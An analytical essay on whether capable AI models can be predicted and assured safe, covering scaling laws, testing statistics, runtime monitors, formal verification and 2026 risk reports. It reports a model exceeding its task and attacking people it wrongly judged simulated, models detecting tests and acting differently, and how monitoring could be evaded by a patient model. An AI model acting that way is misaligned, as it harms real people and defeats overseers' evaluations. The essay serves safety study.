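Inconsistent behaviour can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%. Nobody could have predicted which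 runs would go wrong, and a tester who stopped after ten would have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### Predicting success question by question

Predictability can also mean knowing which questions a model will get right. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and rated each question by how hard people would find it. Larger and more heavily trained models got more right overall. But even the best made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest, and they were more likely than older models to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Users who trusted the models on questions that seemed easy would therefore accept some wrong answers.

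Part of the trouble was that researchers had measured difficulty as if models and people find the same things hard. In 2025 Zhou and a larger group instead rated about 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands. They used 15 models' results to build a profile of each model's abilities, and trained a simple program to predict success from a question's ratings. Microsoft Research, which took part, put the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The method beat other predictors by the most on tasks and benchmarks the program had not seen, where forecasts are most useful. With difficulty measured this way, the models were more predictable than the *Nature* results had suggested.

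An accuracy figure like this depends on how often the model succeeds. Always forecasting success is right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and 99% of the time for one that answers 99% correctly, but it never predicts a failure. As a model improves, its typical answer therefore becomes easier to predict, while its failures become rarer and take more data to study.

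### Predicting averages and trends

Developers have had more success predicting averages. One such average is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ½ has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it ¼ has a loss of 1.39. The average over many tokens is also called log-perplexity.

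In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a scaling law. Given enough data and training, it falls roughly in proportion to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has about 16% less loss. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. By this measure, the stronger model wasn't harder to predict. But loss is an average over a huge amount of text, and you can't tell from it what a model will do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

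Forecasts over calendar time are less reliable than scaling laws because they also depend on how fast developers spend money and improve their methods. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the loss of 13 models on the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator, analysed the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend for nine months would have predicted a fall of 0.017, while the new trend gives 0.117.

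The cause of the break is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. Scaling laws predict loss for a given amount of computation and a given method, so the break doesn't refute them. But forecasters need to know those inputs and can't assume that they will keep changing at the old rate.

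Even a correct forecast of a model's loss would leave much of its capability unpredicted. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*) estimates that among open models with the same loss, capability still rises about half as fast as at the open-model frontier.

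Trends in capability have also changed, and forecasts from the older trends would have greatly underestimated progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* describes how the estimated doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half. Starting at one hour, the horizon would reach 11 hours after two years on the older trend and 116 hours on the newer one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason before answering.

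These breaks make it harder to forecast how soon developers will build stronger models, but they are not evidence that the models themselves are harder to predict than their predecessors.

### From one setting to another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out when an observer who has watched an ideal agent in one setting can predict what it will do in another. They assume the agent has an internal model of the world and always takes the decision that the model ranks highest. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and sees the results of every decision in the original setting, but can't look inside the agent. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that setting.

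In the original setting, the observer can work out the best decision from the data, and a grounded agent will make that decision. Competence makes the agent easier to predict, because an incompetent agent might do anything. As with Vingean uncertainty, the forecast depends on the agent being good at pursuing a known goal.

A new setting can undo this. One of their examples is an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible recover. In the data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they get. In the new setting, every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the AI choose?

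The data don't show how the AI expects patients to respond when their blood pressure is healthy only because of a drug. These patients may respond differently from those who never needed one, so treatment 1 may not be the answer, even though it looks like the obvious one. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would now cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%.

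They prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the outcome is either success or failure and the observer knows nothing else about the patient, the AI will certainly not choose d* if some other decision d satisfies

$$P_d(\text{success and } z) + P_{d^*}(\text{failure and } z) > 1.$$

Here z is the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone, and the probabilities come from the old data. If no d satisfies this, d* would be preferred under some internal model that fits the data. In the example, testing whether treatment 1 rules out treatment 0 gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which isn't enough to rule it out.

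When the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, neither term can be larger than the share of patients who already had condition z, so the sum can exceed 1 only if that share was more than half. Suppose treatment 1 cures 80% of patients with healthy blood pressure and treatment 0 cures 30%. If 90% of patients in the old data had healthy blood pressure, the sum is 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, and the AI will choose treatment 1. If only 60% did, the sum is 0.90, and the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

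A safety case may only need to rule out one dangerous decision, even if several harmless ones remain possible. But real models aren't perfect maximisers of a known goal, so the guarantee applies to them only approximately at best. The theorem doesn't address how much computation the agent uses, so it gives no reason to think that an efficient agent is harder to predict than a wasteful one. Its limit on prediction also applies only to observers who rely on behaviour, since somebody who could read the agent's internal model would know which treatment it favours.

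### Bi-predictability

A paper from February 2026 seems to offer what defenders of the tradeoff need, a proof that any agent must give up some predictability. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define the "bi-predictability" of an agent as

$$P = \frac{MI(S, A;\, S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}.$$

S is the agent's state before it acts, A is its action and S′ is the state that follows. H is entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty in a quantity. MI is mutual information, the number of bits of information that S and A together give about S′. Hafez and colleagues show that P can't exceed ½ in any system without quantum effects. They add that agents stay below this limit, and so "trade maximal predictability for the ability to act".

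The maximum is ½ because two states that determine each other completely contain the same information, and the denominator counts it twice. A value of ½ therefore means perfect prediction, not 50% accuracy.

Including the action makes the measure still harder to interpret, because an unpredictable device can score higher than a predictable one. For example, a device could read a random bit, repeat it as its action and leave the same bit as the next state. Anyone who sees the first bit can predict the action and the next state. S, A and S′ each contain one bit and share that bit, so P = ⅓. A second device has no input. It flips a fair coin to choose its action, and the next state records the result. Nobody can predict its action, but S has no entropy, so P = ½. The paper's definition of an agent excludes both devices, but adding a little noise would make them qualify and barely change their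 scores.

P therefore doesn't correspond to exact prediction, statistical prediction or property verification. Exact prediction depends on how uncertain the action is once the state is known, whereas P measures how closely the outcome is linked to the state and action together. P also has no term for computation or capability, so the bound doesn't show that the tradeoff is a physical constraint.

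The measurements don't support a tradeoff either. A simulated double pendulum, a classic chaotic system, scored 0.48, and trained agents controlling a simulated running robot scored 0.33. Hafez and colleagues interpret the difference as a loss of predictability that comes with agency, but the first device above gets the same score as the robot without losing any predictability. The measure looks more useful for detecting disturbances. Together with three related signals, it detected 89% of those the researchers introduced, such as changes in gravity, compared with 44% for monitoring the robot's reward, although using four signals also gives more chances of a false alarm.

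### Models that suspect a test

Any forecast from test results depends on the model behaving in use as it did in the test. This becomes doubtful when the model can distinguish a test from real use. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait.

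UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases in AISI's tests. Anthropic says that this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's report on the model gives a narrower figure, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

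Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of runs. Normally, 300 runs without misbehaviour would support a failure rate below 1%. Here, only about 12 of those runs would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and 12 runs without misbehaviour support only a failure rate below 22%.

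A model that considers whether a situation is a test may not believe that it is, and it may behave the same either way. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model about a situation is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do there.

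Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these recreations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Comparing one model with the next can't settle this, because size, training data and training methods all change between releases. Changing only a model's awareness of being tested would be more informative. Anthropic tried this in 2025 by suppressing internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. cheema argues that the report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this effect, so readers can't tell in which direction, or by how much, to correct its test results.

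## What the evidence means for assurance

Assurance means giving justified confidence, by proof, test or monitoring, that a system will behave acceptably. It almost never requires exact prediction. A regulator can approve an autopilot without knowing exactly where the rudder will be at a given moment. The best-supported arguments for the tradeoff are about exact prediction, so they pose less of a problem for assurance than their proponents suggest. Other versions of the tradeoff could still prevent particular methods of assurance from working.

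### Testing

Testing relies on statistical prediction. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or about e<sup>−np</sup>. This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

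Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of 300 trials for a failure rate below 1%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. A single failure among those three million trials raises the limit to about 4.7 in three million. The system also has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. For a 90% chance of completing three million trials without a failure, it must fail no more than about once in 28 million trials.

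An AI developer may be able to run three million trials. At a cent each, they would cost $30,000, and if each takes an hour, 10,000 copies of the model can finish them in under two weeks.

Software that flies an aircraft has to meet a far stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred.

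Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate from past repairs. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same doubt applies to using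 AI models to check one another, since developers train them on much the same text.

The testing time needed depends heavily on how often a system acts. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a controller that acts ten times a second needs the full 1.14 million years, but by the same arithmetic one that acts once a day needs only 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

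Efficient computing makes it possible to collect the hours in simulation instead. A million simulated aircraft would fly 10<sup>10</sup> hours in about 14 months. But the simulator would have to reproduce whatever causes the one failure in a billion flights, and nobody can check that by observing a few thousand real flights.

All these figures assume that conditions in use match those in the tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the record then no longer applies. Even a small change in conditions can greatly weaken a strict limit. If a share s of the situations in use are of a kind the tests left out, the failure rate could be as high as about s + 3/n, where n is the number of trials. With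 three million trials and s equal to one in a thousand, the limit is about one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

Testing doesn't require predicting each action, so it would still work if the tradeoff affected only exact prediction. It would fail if greater capability made a system's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Models that detect signs of a test are a serious problem for this reason, since they may behave differently when they are tested.

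### Proving that a whole system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, think that tests alone can't give enough assurance for powerful AI. They propose an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
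- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on a probability, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier may check its outputs instead of its internals.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without saying how likely each act is, and proving that the AI is safe in every case. This avoids the need to predict what people will do, but the AI must be more cautious and so performs worse. Suppose a delivery vehicle takes two seconds to stop, and pedestrians might run in any direction at 3 metres a second. The vehicle may move only while nobody is within 6 metres of its path, which rules out most streets. If it drives slowly enough to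 stop in half a second, the distance shrinks to 1.5 metres.

Critics mainly object that no world model will be good enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal that depends on modelling biology in effect requires a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

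Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this bound is about 92% for a single day. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in 86 million, and by the rule of three, establishing that would take more than eight years of error-free observation. A proof built on a world model learned from data therefore has the same weaknesses as testing.

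They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out harm in everything that might happen. They more convincingly point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

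The proposal was still largely a plan in 2026. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a "vision" of world models that an agent can both learn and formally analyse. It cites partial successes, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through the agent's memory, its planning or the feedback it learns from. Planning may even favour the rare situations that the model gets wrong, because a mistaken forecast can make a bad plan look excellent.

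Cheaper AI-written proofs would help with the verifier, but not with deciding whether the world model is true.

The tradeoff poses the greatest threat to this kind of assurance, which requires verifying properties for everything the system can affect. If capable agents need irreducible computation, a proof that must follow an agent's own reasoning may be infeasible. A proof about outputs would avoid that difficulty but would still need a world model.

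### Runtime assurance

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about the complex part of a system. In runtime assurance, a complex controller flies an aircraft while a simple monitor checks its distance from a limit, such as the lowest safe height. If the aircraft gets too close, a simple backup takes over. Only the monitor and the backup need verifying, much as the infusion pump needed a proof only for its cap. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and the standards body ASTM published a version for unmanned aircraft in 2017.

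The US Air Force has used a system of this type on F-16 fighters since 2014, where the human pilot is the unpredictable part. A computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a terrain map. If any further delay would bring the path too close to the ground, the computer takes over, recovers the aircraft and returns control to the pilot. The system has saved pilots who had passed out.

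Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, takes one second to roll upright and can then accelerate upwards at 40 metres per second squared. It loses 100 metres while rolling and 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 metres while pulling up, so the backup must take over at least 225 metres above the ground. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the aircraft can descend another 10 metres between checks, so the margin must be 10 metres larger. At twice the rate of descent, the aircraft loses 700 metres while rolling and pulling up.

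In the proof, a state is recoverable if the backup can keep the aircraft safe from there. The monitor leaves the pilot in control only if the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the pilot does in the meantime. Otherwise, the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one. The same reasoning would apply if an AI were flying, however strange its decisions.

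A backup simple enough to be free of faults also avoids Butler and Finelli's objection to voting, because two ordinary programs may fail on the same inputs but a backup with no faults never fails. Suppose tests show that the main controller needs the backup on at most one flight in 10,000, and engineers estimate a one in a thousand chance that the backup has any fault. The chance of a crash is then at most one in ten million per flight, even if a faulty backup would fail every time. Testing the main controller takes about 30,000 flights, whereas testing the whole aircraft to one in ten million would take 30 million. The calculation assumes that the two figures don't depend on the same mistake, such as a wrong map of the terrain.

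Running the monitor and the backup takes little computation. The main drawback is lost performance, because a cautious monitor sometimes interrupts a manoeuvre that would have been safe.

Runtime assurance needs a limit that a simple program can recognise, and a safe fallback that still works when the limit is near. Both conditions hold when an AI agent that manages a customer's data tries to delete a database, because the monitor can recognise the command and safely refuse it. An agent that adjusts ventilators in a hospital has obvious limits, but switching it off may kill a patient. An agent that slowly talks a lonely user out of seeing friends never crosses a limit that a simple program could recognise. The proof also assumes that the agent can't alter the monitor or feed it false readings, which is a stronger assumption for an AI that is good at hacking than for a pilot.

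Some tasks have no fallback because of their physics. A Falcon 9 rocket booster can't hover and try again when landing, because even one engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the nearly empty booster weighs. The theorems on unpredictability give no reason to think that most valuable tasks are like this. If they were, runtime assurance would be of little use, because good performance would be possible only where no simple backup could recover.

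### Checking each output

Checking answers with certificates or tests such as Freivalds' verifies a property of one output at a time. This is worthwhile when checking an answer takes little computation compared with producing it.

Let g be the cost of producing an output, v the cost of checking it and a the share of outputs that pass. Each accepted output then costs (g + v)/a on average. Suppose a coding agent costs $2 per attempt, an automatic check costs 10 cents and half the attempts pass. An accepted program then costs $4.20. If a person has to check each attempt instead, at $100 per check, an accepted program costs $204.

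If the agent's price drops to 20 cents, an accepted program costs $200.40 with the human checker, slightly less than before, but the verification overhead rises from about 100 times the agent's price to about 1,000 times. The overhead can therefore rise simply because unchecked work has become cheaper. This rise also puts pressure on companies to skip the check.

Imperfect checks do worst on the hardest tasks. If a checker accepts every good answer and one bad answer in ten, and half of an AI's answers are good, about 9% of the accepted answers are bad. If the task is so hard that only 1% of the answers are good, 1,000 attempts yield 10 good answers and 99 bad ones that pass, so about 91% of the accepted answers are bad. Letting the AI retry until an answer passes doesn't help, because most of the answers that pass are still bad. An exact check, like that of a formal proof, doesn't have this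 problem.

The method fails altogether when nobody can state what a good output is. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so a precise definition would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. "Harm" also has borderline cases on which people disagree. Methods such as debate rely on human judgement instead of a definition, but their guarantees depend on conditions that real disputes may not meet.

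Testing has the same gap. Someone has to decide whether each of three million trials was a failure, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging the answers can take much longer than producing them. This problem is unrelated to efficiency, because an inefficient chatbot would be just as hard to judge.

### Accepting slower systems

Developers could also build only systems they know how to check, and accept that these are slower or less capable. Civil engineering gives some support for this. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

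In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argued that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans selling drugs without them. He described a toy case in which a neural network had learned to add. An automated tool converted what it had learned into a Python program, and his team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Where this works, developers can train a system freely and then replace it with a program they can verify. Addition is an easy case, though, and nobody knows how much of what a language model does could be converted this way.

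Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software. But he thinks building such software *instead of* generally capable AI would be "uncompetitive". A company that accepts a large overhead may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

Falling computing costs help less with this than one might expect. Suppose the price of computation halves every h years. A checkable system with verification overhead o will cost what the unchecked one costs today after

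$$h \log_2(1+o) \text{ years}.$$

If h is one year, the repeatable model server's overhead of 0.62 amounts to a delay of about eight months, and randomized smoothing's overhead of 10,000 to a delay of 13 years.

A buyer who needs a fixed level of performance, such as a hospital that wants an infusion pump, waits only once and can afford the checkable system from then on. A company competing to have the most capable model doesn't catch up by waiting, because computing gets cheaper for its rivals too. It stays eight months behind as long as the overhead stays at 0.62, and falls further behind if the overhead grows with capability. The formula also assumes that more computation can make up the difference in performance, which it hasn't yet done for certified image classifiers.

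Whether a checkable system is worth its extra cost also depends on how much damage failures do. If checkability adds 60 cents to a $1 run and prevents one failure in every million runs, it is worth paying for when each failure does more than $600,000 of damage. A company that would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage will not buy the checkable system unless each failure does more than $6 million of damage. Liability rules can correct this by making companies pay for all the damage they cause. A law that binds every competitor also keeps careful companies from being at a disadvantage, at least within one country.

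It is hard to say how strong this pressure is in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers a dispute between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company raises the industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier. Companies do sometimes accept a delay, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, though only after a series of incidents that year.

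### What assurance rests on in 2026

Without proofs, developers of leading language models argue from tests and monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes such an argument in eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade human oversight methods. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's summary, calls this the most important claim because many of the others depend on it. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment in its models and thinks they probably couldn't hide it, so it concludes that there is probably none.

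How much the lack of evidence proves depends on how likely Anthropic would be to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is severely misaligned, and that oversight would reveal this with probability d. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}.$$

It falls from 10% to about 0.6% when d is 95%, but only to 5.3% when d is 50%, and it hardly changes when d is 10%.

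Anthropic expects a misaligned model to make several harmful attempts, at least one of which monitoring would catch. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. A model that waits for one good opportunity would go undetected 70% of the time, and one that has learned where the monitoring is weak might never be caught. This argument, like the one for voting programs, depends on independence that nobody has shown. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

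Three members of METR reviewed this argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

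Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Assurance based on limited capability conflicts with building more capable systems, because each improvement weakens it. This conflict is the closest current practice comes to the tradeoff, but it doesn't concern how efficiently the models compute. This kind of assurance also depends on measuring capability well, which is getting harder. METR examined an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI doing research. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so Anthropic's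 case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A developer might therefore not notice when limited capability stops being a good reason for confidence.
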